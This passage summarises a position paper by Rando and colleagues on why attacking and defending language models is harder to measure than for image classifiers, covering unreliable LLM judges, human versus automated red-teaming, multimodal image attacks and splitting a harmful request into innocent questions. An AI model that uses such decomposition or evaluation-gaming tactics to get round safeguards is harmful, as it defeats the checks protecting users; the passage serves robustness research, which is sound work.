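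Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the success of an attack is harder to judge with a language model than with an image classifier. An attack on a classifier succeeds if it causes a wrong label within a fixed perturbation budget. An attack on a language model usually succeeds if it produces a harmful answer, but people disagree about what is harmful. A human judge without expertise can't easily tell whether instructions for a bomb would work. Researchers often use another language model as the judge, and some of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as harmful. A defence that filters answers in much the same way as the judge can get a nearly perfect score without being effective.

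This removes much of the advantage that attackers had with images, because outsiders can no longer confirm a success just by reading a label. Defenders are also worse off. Any text might draw out a harmful answer, so there is no natural budget. Some threat models even let the attacker retrain the model. Gradients are less useful because text changes by whole words or word fragments, not by small amounts. Rando and colleagues report that people still found stronger attacks than automated methods did, so a defender can't rely on a program to find the worst case. Companies also update their models without notice, which makes results hard to reproduce.

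Attackers can also alter images to mislead models that process both pictures and text, often by disrupting the way the model matches the two.

Rando and colleagues discuss several objections, including that newer language models seem harder to attack than older ones, and that preventing certain answers in every context might be simpler than labelling every image correctly. They reply that newer models have improved mainly against typical attacks and hardly at all against the worst ones, and that a user can split a harmful request into several innocent questions. Their paper appeared at ICML in 2026 with its main claim unchanged. Two of its four authors, Carlini and Tramèr, had also led many of the re-tests of image defences, so the paper is not an independent check on that work.

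They recommend that researchers who want to understand robustness, rather than expose an urgent danger, choose narrow problems with exact definitions, like those that norm budgets provided for images. They admit that ten years of work have not solved even that problem, but it at least allowed researchers to measure their progress.
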